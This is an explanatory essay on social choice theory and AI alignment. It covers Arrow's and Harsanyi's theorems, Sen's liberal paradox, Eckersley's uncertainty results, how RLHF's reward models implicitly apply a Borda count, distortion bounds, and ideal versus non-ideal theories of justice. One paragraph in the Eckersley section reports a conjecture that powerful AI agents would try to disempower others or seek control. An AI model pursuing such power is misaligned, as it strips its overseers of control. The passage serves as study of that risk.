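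If society also ranks A at least as high as B, it must rank A above C, which only the ABC part wanted. If it ranks B above A, only the BCA part wanted that. Either way, one part has prevailed against everyone else on a pair of options. By independence, it would still prevail on that pair however people ranked the other options. A further step extends this to every pair, so the part is decisive on its own. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

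The theorem concerns rules that must work for any preferences people might have. It does not imply that humanity's actual preferences conflict in this way. Someone might object that humanity has only one set of reflective values, so a single ranking for those values would be enough. The economist Ian Little made a similar objection in 1952. He argued that if tastes changed, we would have a new world and a new ranking, which would not need any particular relation to the old one.

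Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew everybody's preferences. Developers building a system today around what people would want after reflection must also choose a rule before they know those preferences, so Little's objection helps them less than it might seem. Economists have also proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences, though these replace independence with a different condition.

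Meeting Arrow's conditions would not make a rule fair. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, points out that a rule that split all the power between two people would satisfy non-dictatorship.

### Comparing how much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings. The permissive group might find a refusal mildly annoying while the cautious group is terrified of burglars, but the rankings would be the same if the permissive group cared intensely and the cautious group only mildly. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's, because he thought nobody could say how strong one person's preference had to be to outweigh someone else's.

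The economist Amartya Sen took the theorem as evidence that rankings alone provide too little information for good social choices, while the political scientist William Riker read it as proof that populist democracy is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, using only rankings is easier to defend in a voting method than in a method for judging how well people's lives would go. Election officials may have good reasons to collect only rankings, but someone who wants to define the best future for humanity has less reason to ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose.

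Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels does not solve Arrow's problem unless those measurements can be compared between people.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955. He measured the strength of preferences through choices between lotteries. Suppose the permissive group is indifferent between getting warnings for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 percent chance of plain compliance and a 20 percent chance of refusal. On a scale where plain compliance is worth 1 and refusal 0, that group then values warnings at 0.8.

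Harsanyi made three assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which require among other things that preferences are complete and consistent. Society's preferences obey them too. And if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. He proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

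Here uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is that person's weight. The formula may also include a constant, which never affects a choice. If society also prefers whatever is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive. Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi used information that Arrow excluded and required a ranking for only one set of preferences.

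The theorem does not determine the weights, so it does not give an end-state definition an exact target, even though a machine could maximise a weighted sum. In the lock-picking case, the groups' utilities might be as follows.

| | Comply (A) | Warnings (B) | Refuse (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive group | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cautious group | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strict group | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | **1.8** | 1.5 |
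| Sum after doubling the strict group's numbers | 2.0 | 1.8 | **2.5** |

Doubling the strict group's numbers doesn't change how it ranks the responses or which gambles it would accept. A utility scale has no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But the doubling changes the best response from warnings to refusal. Giving everyone "equal weight" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how to convert one person's units into another's.

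One solution is to make everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, as in the table's first three rows, but each group's scores then depend on which options are included. Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, D, which is to comply and also post the instructions publicly. The cautious group thinks D is as much worse than A as A is worse than B, while the other groups give D a score of 0.1. To fit between 0 and 1 again, the cautious group's scores have to become 0 for D, 0.5 for A, 0.75 for C and 1 for B.

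The totals are now 2.0 for plain compliance, 1.8 for warnings, 1.75 for refusal and 0.2 for D. Plain compliance wins because the group that disliked it most dislikes D even more, which raises plain compliance's score on that group's scale. The choice therefore depends on an option that nobody would choose, which Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent. A scale from 0 to 1 also gives someone who hardly cares about the answer as much influence as someone whose safety depends on it.

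Rough comparisons between people are still possible, and they can settle lopsided cases. Most people would agree that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mosquito bite is for another, and doctors make harder comparisons when they decide whom to treat first. But in the table, warnings stay ahead only while the strict group's numbers count for less than 1.3 times as much as everybody else's. An exact target would have to specify how much each person's numbers count, even in cases this close, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no way to work that out.

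### When private choices conflict with what everybody wants

A weighted sum also counts people's preferences about each other's private lives. Sen proved in 1970 that such preferences cause problems even for rules that don't add anything up. He showed that no rule for choosing an option can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work for any preferences people might have. It must never choose an option if everybody prefers another. And at least two people must each have their own preference prevail on some private matter, meaning a choice between two options that differ only in ways that concern that person.

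Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to have to read it, would next prefer reading it herself, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

The prude is entitled to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers nobody. The libertine is entitled to decide whether she reads it or nobody does, and she prefers to read it. Respecting both choices leaves the libertine with the book. But both would prefer the prude to have it, so the rule cannot give it to the libertine either. The theorem holds without Arrow's independence condition or a full ranking.

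Mishra applies this to AI models that learn from people's judgements of their answers, and concludes that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that no method is guaranteed to work for every possible combination of preferences, and the conflict arises only when people care enough about what others do in private. An assistant can also give two users different answers. Whoever writes an exact target still has to decide whether personal liberty or unanimous preference gives way when they conflict, and people may disagree about that too.

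### Values that resist a single scale

So far, we have assumed that each person can rank all the options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that even one person's values always fit into a single utility function. Such a function requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. But they argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

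A member of the cautious group may care about both people's freedom to learn and the victims of burglary, and be unable to say whether plain compliance is better or worse than refusal. If she were exactly indifferent, even a tiny improvement to the instructions, such as a clearer diagram, should make her prefer compliance. If she is still just as torn after the improvement, then she was not indifferent between the original options.

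Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with partial rankings, which leave some pairs of options unranked, or with several numbers instead of one. Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to these preferences, because it assumes complete ones. Instead of adding preferences together, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A medical assistant and a legal assistant could follow different standards without anyone having to rank every possible outcome.

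### Eckersley's step from impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He began with population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that several plausible principles in this field cannot all hold. One of his results uses four principles, and the conflict between them is easiest to see in an example that starts with a million people who all have a very high welfare of 100.

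1. *Dominance addition.* Raise those people to 101 and add a billion others with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone who was there before is better off, so the world is no worse.
2. *Inequality aversion.* Give everybody a welfare of 2. If there were enough people at the bottom, this more equal world is at least as good.
3. *Egalitarian dominance.* Raise everybody to 3, which makes the world better.
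4. *Quality.* Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose the original million people are such a population. Their world is then at least as good as the one in which everybody has a welfare of 3.

The first three steps imply that the final world is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it is not. The particular numbers don't matter. No complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles.

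Some philosophers respond by giving up a principle. They accept, for example, the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives can be better than a small and very happy one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. He wanted the system's objective to include uncertainty instead, and proved how much uncertainty it would need.

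If the system may leave some comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two undecided in a cycle like this one. If it accepted the first three steps, they would imply that the final world is better than the original, so it could not consistently leave only the fourth undecided.

The system might instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 100 percent. The system must therefore assign at least one principle a 25 percent or greater chance of being wrong. For a cycle of n steps, the minimum is 1/n. By the same arithmetic, a system that tried to respect all three lock-picking majorities would have to assign at least one of them a one-in-three or greater chance of being mistaken.

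There could still be a correct ranking despite these results. Eckersley said that his probabilities are compatible with a single correct ranking that nobody knows. The results also leave room for some end-state definitions, since an ideal could be a precise partial ranking. A system would match it by choosing any of the options that the ideal leaves unranked, but the ideal would then not settle every choice.

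The system still has to act when it is uncertain. Eckersley listed several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and doing more research. Under one of his rules, the system takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. This rule requires a supervisor and someone to set the margin.

He also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while agents unsure of their objectives would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of goals. The second claim is doubtful, because an unsure agent might still want control so that it can act freely once it learns what to aim for.

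### Setting a bar instead of a ranking

Developers could instead set a minimum standard, under which a response only has to be acceptable, not the best. In one simple version, each group can veto the response it ranks last. The permissive group vetoes refusal, the cautious group vetoes plain compliance and the strict group vetoes warnings, so no response passes. If rejecting a response takes a majority, every response passes, because only a third of the population ranks each one last.

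No threshold in between would help. Exactly a third of people object to each response, so any threshold based only on the number of objectors will accept all three or reject all three.

A minimum standard avoids the cycle because it does not rank acceptable responses against each other. In Arrow's terms, it violates weak Pareto. If everyone preferred warnings to plain compliance and both met the standard, it would still treat them as equal. That would be a serious fault in a definition of the best outcome, but it is tolerable in a minimum standard.

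The veto rule also favours the strict group. If every option is vetoed and the assistant does nothing, it has in effect refused, which is that group's first choice. Rules that favour a default can be reasonable, as when a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. But someone has to argue for the default, and refusing to explain how locks work has drawbacks too.

The bar can separate the three responses only if it has a rule about whose objections count, or which kinds. It might count only objections about a serious risk to somebody. The cautious group's fear of burglary could qualify, while the permissive group's annoyance at a refusal and the strict group's contempt for token gestures of responsibility would not. Plain compliance would then fail and the other two responses would pass. The strict group could reply that companies do harm by pretending to be responsible, and the three groups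 would be arguing again, though about a narrower question.

The bar also shouldn't depend on which response people rank last. If the assistant gained a fourth option that everybody hated, nobody would rank any of the original three last, so all three would pass. It makes more sense to ask people whether each response is acceptable in itself. Arrow assumed that people submit only rankings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on his theorem, letting them submit grades offers a way around it. Grades work only if "unacceptable" means roughly the same thing to everyone. This still requires comparing people's judgments, but much more coarsely than Harsanyi's weights do.

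### Fair principles instead of one true ranking

Gabriel would rather look for principles that people can accept as fair than for the correct moral theory. He argues that even if someone found the true morality, evidence and reason alone would probably not convince everyone else. People would still hold different reasonable beliefs about how to live, and a powerful system built on one of those beliefs would impose it on people who don't share it. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he thinks people may agree on principles for a particular subject for quite different reasons.

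He considers three ways to find such principles. One is to start from what people already agree on, perhaps human rights, which have support in several cultural traditions. But people agree most widely on rights against being harmed, which leave many decisions open and would hardly help the assistant decide whether to add a warning. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found agreement on broad principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean.

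Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. For example, they might choose a policy on lock-picking without knowing whether they will be a locksmith, someone locked out of their house or a burglary victim. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested part of this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who did not know their own position more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the pattern better than politics or attitudes to risk did. However, these participants were unaware of their position only within the experiment, and they still knew their moral beliefs.

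Gabriel also considers democratic discussion and voting, which could give the principles legitimacy because people would have actively endorsed them. He admits that this may bring back the paradoxes of social choice, since people would have to decide who votes and how.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common targets, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", because they think neither gives a system enough guidance when several parties are involved or adequately addresses the need to justify the system's actions to the people they affect. In the lock-picking case, those people include the neighbours as well as the user. Gabriel and Keeling argue that the proper target is the principles that result from fair processes, and that these principles can cover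 different contexts without assuming that everybody shares the same values.

Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem’s problem*, argue that Gabriel too quickly dismissed an individual's idealised preferences as a target. They may be right about a single person, but two people's idealised preferences can differ, and someone would still have to combine them.

The main objection to fair processes is that they move the dispute to what counts as fair. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends some randomness in decisions made by algorithms. If the three groups have equally strong claims, a fair process might be a lottery that gives each response a one-in-three chance. Giving priority to the worst-off would instead mean choosing the response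 that keeps the largest loss to anyone as small as possible, which requires comparing losses between people. Majority voting would bring back the cycle, and human rights might permit all three responses. To choose fairly among these procedures, people would first have to agree on a fair way to choose.

This objection is right that a fair process cannot produce an exact target from nothing. But it is weaker if people disagree less about procedures than about outcomes, as they often seem to in countries where the losers of an election accept the result. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, given how many past societies accepted serious injustices. If people can repeat the process, they can correct such errors later.

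*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* offers a more modest model, based on the officials and regulated companies that already make controversial decisions for other people. The public has reason to accept a health official's decision if elected bodies indirectly oversee the official and the official can give reasons that are open to challenge. By the same standard, a developer would have to explain its rule for counting objections to the people the rule affects, including those who never use the assistant, and somebody outside the company would need the power to make it change the rule. The developer would not have to prove that its rule was the only fair one.

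## How does today's training combine people's preferences?

Developers who train language models on people's judgements combine those judgements by some rule, whether or not they chose it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems in effect combine votes, often without anyone examining how they are counted. The standard method for training language models on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

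### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with annotators, people who each see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. The developer then uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score, r. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z depends only on the gap between their scores:

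chance of choosing y over z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scored response rises to 73 percent with a gap of 1 and 88 percent with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable. If two of them disagree, it treats the difference as noise around a shared opinion.

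In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty limits over-optimisation of the reward model, which is only a proxy. If this step works perfectly, it has the same effect as the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway junction, with rewards as the scores. A weaker penalty means more optimising power, k.

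### The Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that RLHF implicitly combines annotators' preferences by Borda count. They assumed an idealised case in which the developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every possible pair, and the reward model can give any response any score. The scores then rank each response by how often annotators would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, which gives the same order as a Borda count.

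If the reward model predicts that a response wins less often overall than it really does, raising the response's score improves the fit. At the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so it also has a higher actual one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual averages in 1929 while working out how to score tournaments.

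Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses in the order P, Q, R, and 40 percent rank them Q, R, P. A majority prefers P to each of the other two. But if first place earns two points and second place earns one, Q averages 1.4 points, P 1.2 and R 0.4. The best-fitting rewards also put Q first, at about 0.31, with P at 0 and R at −1.24.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
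|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 60% | 42% |
| P against R | 60% | 78% |
| Q against R | 100% | 82% |

The reward model gives each response a single score, which can't fit all three results, so it gets each response's average right but the comparison between P and Q wrong. If the language model starts out giving each response a third of the time, it ends up giving Q 51 percent of the time and P 38 percent at k = 1. At k = 10, it gives Q more than 95 percent of the time.

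If the developer removes R from the comparisons, P wins. Nobody prefers R to Q, yet including R changes whether P or Q wins. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition.

Ordinary data cleaning can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the split vote on each pair with the majority's choice. The method then becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and P comes first. Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer R to Q, Q would fall to 0.8 points and P would win. This illustrates the incentive to misreport that Siththaranjan and colleagues found.

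In the lock-picking cycle, the three responses tie on Borda points, so they all get the same reward. Training on equal rewards doesn't favor any of them, so the text the model learned from before RLHF determines how often it gives each one.

A better reward model would not help with this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from cycles in people's preferences, which no set of scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can expose more cycles. In experiments that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

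### Counting the same answer twice

Q gains points by easily beating R, so the result also depends on how often R appears. Language models tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the annotators compare ten responses, each a wording of P, Q or R, and choose at random between two wordings of the same answer. The wordings of Q score highest if three of the ten responses are wordings of R, but the wordings of P score highest if only one is. The winner changes when R's share of the responses passes a fifth, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

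Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split a weight between them. Adding another paraphrase then barely changes the scores, as long as people's preferences differ little between similar responses.

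The repaired rule stops accidents of sampling from deciding the winner, but the winner can still depend on how someone chooses to measure similarity. In the example, Q would win if R's region covered more than a fifth of the space, and P would win if it covered less.

### Overruling everybody

A Borda count never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it. Real reward models can make this mistake because they score all responses with one limited set of parameters instead of choosing each score separately. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with one annotator and three responses.

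For example, each response might have two features, with values of (1, 0) for X, (0, 0) for Y and (−0.01, 0.01) for Z. The annotator adds half the first feature to the second, so she scores X at 0.5, Z at 0.005 and Y at 0. The reward model also uses a weighted sum of the features, but the overall size of its weights is limited. Since X differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, training puts nearly all the weight there. Z has slightly less of that feature than Y, so the reward model ranks Z below Y, even though the only annotator prefers Z.

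Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect as an explicit limit on the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters, can also fail in this way. They treat the voters as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a response worse on every principle could earn the higher reward.

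They also found conditions under which the problem disappears for simple linear reward models. Roughly, the comparisons must cover every direction of difference between responses equally, and every pair of responses must differ by the same amount. Even then, the learned ranking can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Developers could try to meet these conditions because they can choose which comparisons to collect, though no real dataset is so uniform. The proofs show that such failures are possible but don't estimate how common they are.

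### How much welfare is lost

A method can break a voting principle without making people much worse off. Suppose everybody in the first example values their favourite response at 1 and their least favourite at 0. P's average value is then 0.6, and Q's is 0.4 + 0.6v, where v is Q's value to the 60 percent who rank it second. If v is more than a third, Q is better on average, so the Borda count picked the better response even though the majority preferred P. The annotators' rankings contain no information about v.

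Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any available policy could achieve to the average welfare the method achieves. With a distortion of 2.5, people might get only 40 percent of the welfare they could have had.

In their model, each person's values for the responses lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own. A number β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Measuring everyone on the same scale sets aside the problem of weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

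(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Without a drift penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, and for large β it can reach at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that has no separate reward model.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
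|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because someone who always picks the response they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose a fifth of users value response S at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value S at 0 and every other response at 0.1. If β is 5, the first group chooses S more than 99 percent of the time. The second group chooses against S 62 percent of the time, despite having only a weak preference. S therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other response. Even with unlimited data of this kind, a developer could hardly tell which response is S, although users value S at 0.2 on average and each other response at 0.08.

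### When the comparisons don't match the model

The drift penalty can make RLHF's distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may be unbounded.

Their proof uses a case like the following. One user in 1,000 values response U at 1 and responses T and V at 0. Everybody else values V at 1, T at 0.1 and U at 0. Suppose β is 10 and V appears in the comparisons thousands of times as often as T or U. U beats V about 0.10 percent of the time, because a few users prefer it, while T beats V only 0.06 percent of the time. The reward model therefore scores U above T.

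This would not matter if the trained model could give V, but the starting model almost never gives V, and the limit on drift keeps it rare. That leaves T and U, and training favours U even though T's average value is about 100 times U's.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model gives, and isn't inherent to RLHF. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, they find that distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of how many times as common any response is in one set as in the other. If that ratio is at most 1,000, B is about 7.

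When the two sets match, distortion is proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" and concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The reply makes the case of T, U and V look like an avoidable mistake, because a developer can ask annotators to compare responses from the model it is about to train. The loss in the case of S remains, because it arises even when the two sets match.

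### Other ways to count

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average, rather than giving responses scores. In the first example, it always gives P, and in the lock-picking cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion, whatever the limit on drift and whatever the mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model.

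This guarantee covers only the worst case, so NLHF will not always do better than RLHF. For example, if the 60 percent value Q at 0.9, NLHF still gives P, which is worth 0.6 on average, even though Q is worth 0.94.

The NLHF guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population, so one group could still lose a lot. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Its method can give people different responses depending on their groups. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

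Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup makes little difference to anyone else. But a neighbour who fears burglary gains nothing from getting a different answer about locks. Someone also has to list the groups in advance, and small groups need more data.

Developers could also collect more information from each annotator. With only one comparison per person, they cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist and how common they are. A developer could then optimise for average welfare or for a more equal distribution of it. How long people take to choose may also be a clue to how much they care.

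### Whether a bound is good enough

These results mean that standard RLHF cannot show that a system matches an exact ideal. When each person gives only one comparison, the same data can fit several populations whose best responses differ. Richer data would help, but the developer would still have to choose what to maximise.

A minimum standard can tolerate an error if the error has a known limit. At a β of 1, the limits in the table imply that RLHF without a drift penalty achieves at least 85 percent of the best possible average welfare, but at a β of 10 they guarantee only 4 percent. To rely on such a figure, a developer would have to estimate β, check that the comparisons match the model's own responses, and show that the reward model is close enough to the idealised one. People can investigate all three without knowing humanity's ideal values. The flaws therefore limit what RLHF can guarantee,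 but they don't rule it out as a way to meet a modest standard.

However, average welfare may be the wrong thing to guarantee. A response that delights 999 people and ruins the life of one can have a nearly perfect average. Distortion also measures a response only against the best one available, so a response can have low distortion and still be bad if all the available responses are bad.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a method closer to a minimum standard. It summarises a model by how its choices affect each person's welfare, compared with choosing at random between two options. A developer can then look for the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep the harm to any person or group below a set limit. The paper illustrates such rules with people's preferences about kidney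 allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

The method assumes that everyone's values are weighted sums of known features. It also requires separate estimates of each person's or group's preferences, which standard RLHF does not provide because it pools people's comparisons. The developer has to choose the limit on harm and how much each person's welfare counts towards the total.

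## Can improvement be judged without knowing the ideal?

A minimum standard is only useful if people can tell that one system is better than another without first describing a perfect one. Political philosophers have had much the same argument about justice. They use "ideal theory" for work that describes a perfectly just society, and "non-ideal theory" for work on what would make an unjust society better. Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) separates three contrasts that writers use these terms for and often confuse: whether a theory assumes that everyone obeys the rules, whether it has to be realistic, and whether it describes an end state or the transition towards one. The last is the closest to the dispute over alignment.

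### Why Rawls put the ideal first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls looked for principles of justice for a society where nearly everyone follows them and no severe hardship gets in the way. He knew that no real society is like this, but he thought that this approach, which he called ideal theory, offers "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems" of real injustice. The ideal would give reformers a long-term target and a benchmark for judging existing institutions, which are unjust to the extent that they depart from it without good reason.

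Rawls treated the wrongness of slavery as a fixed point, so any ideal that permitted slavery had to be rejected. He did not claim that people need a finished theory before they can recognise an injustice. He meant an ideal to help with harder cases, which people cannot settle by unaided judgement.

### Sen's mountains

Amartya Sen replied that a perfect standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two real options. He made this argument in the article "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006) and the book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A 2008 lecture, also called *The Idea of Justice*, contains a short version.

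Sen argued that comparing two things doesn't require a perfect standard, because the comparison usually depends only on those two. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help people compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, since they still have to measure both. His political example compared the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with the same country after it had insured them all and changed nothing else. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust would class both as unjust, even though most people would still say that the second is better.

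Knowing the ideal is also not enough to compare societies, because they can fall short of it in different ways. Suppose one country censors its newspapers and another leaves a tenth of its children without a school. Knowing that a perfectly just country would do neither doesn't settle which of the two is further from perfection. Somebody still has to weigh a free press against schooling.

Sen accepted that his method would leave some pairs of options unranked. He also pointed out that even many sound comparisons may not identify a best option, unless the ranking is complete and consistent and there are finitely many options. He thought this mattered little, because people can agree to end a famine while disagreeing about much else.

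The mountain analogy works partly because everyone agrees on how to measure height. But some comparisons need an ideal. A judge must have seen the original painting to say which of two copies is more faithful, because faithfulness means resemblance to the original. A defender of Rawls could say that "more just" also means "closer to an ideal", in this case perfect justice.

But the defender then has to say how to measure closeness to the perfect society. If closer means less oppressive, people can compare two societies by how much oppression each contains, without referring to the perfect one. They would need to refer to it only if justice required an exact middle amount of something, so that both more and less were worse, and it is hard to think of a plausible example.

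So Sen seems right about most comparisons, though this does not make ideals useless. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, rejects the claim that theorists can do without ideals altogether, but agrees with Sen that theorists should shift their effort towards changes that would make societies more just. An ideal can help people notice faults they have got used to.

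Whether people can judge improvement in alignment without knowing the ideal depends on what "more aligned" means. Under an end-state definition, it means closer to the ideal values, just as "more faithful" means closer to an original, so nobody can apply it without knowing those values. A minimum standard has to use measures that people can apply without that knowledge, such as how many people a system harms.

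### When the next step up is a dead end

Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, a review of Sen's *The Idea of Justice*, that Sen neither uses an ideal to judge societies nor pursues one in action. The second position is easier to attack. *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (A. John Simmons, 2010) uses Sen's mountain analogy against him. A walker can tell which of two nearby hills is higher without knowing where the highest mountain is. But a walker who wants to reach that mountain may go the wrong way by climbing the nearest hill.

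Gerald Gaus developed the picture in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Imagine a row of possible societies in which neighbours have similar institutions, and give each a score for justice:

3, 5, 4, 2, 9

A society that starts at a value of 3 and takes only single steps that improve it will move to 5 and stop, because the next step would lower its value to 4, so it never reaches 9. Gaus calls such landscapes rugged. They arise because institutions interact, so a change that helps in one setting does harm in another.

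Simmons's objection depends on this ruggedness. If the scores were 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, every improving step would lead towards the best society, and the walker could reach it without knowing where it was. At the other extreme, if a society's score gave no clue to its neighbours' scores, nobody could work out where the best society was. Gaus concluded that an ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes.

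Gaus also doubted how well people can know a distant ideal. They know most about societies similar to their own, because they have lived in them or watched others do so, and least about societies that are very different. He later drew on research into forecasting, which found that even the best forecasters of social and political events do little better than chance beyond about five to ten years. So someone who is guided by a distant ideal may ask people to give up a fairly certain improvement for a very uncertain one.

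We can use the row of numbers to estimate how certain they would need to be. Suppose a society at 5 is planning for ten years, and each step takes a year.

| Plan | Total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Stay at 5 | 50 |
| Cross to the far society, which is worth 9 as hoped | 78 |
| Cross, find that it is worth only 2, and be stuck there | 22 |
| Cross, find that it is worth only 2, and walk back to 5 | 39 |

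Being able to turn back makes a distant and doubtful goal much more reasonable to try for. If the society can't turn back, the journey is worth the risk only if the chance of finding a 9 is above 50 percent, but if it can, a 28 percent chance is enough.

Defenders of ideal theory usually reply that reformers can revise their ideal as they learn. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for making sacrifices now. The philosopher Karl Popper had already objected that if the aim changes along the way, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one.

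Sometimes the best choice is one that people know is not ideal. In Frank Jackson's 1991 example, a doctor has three drugs. One will relieve the patient's illness without curing it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should give the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would work better.

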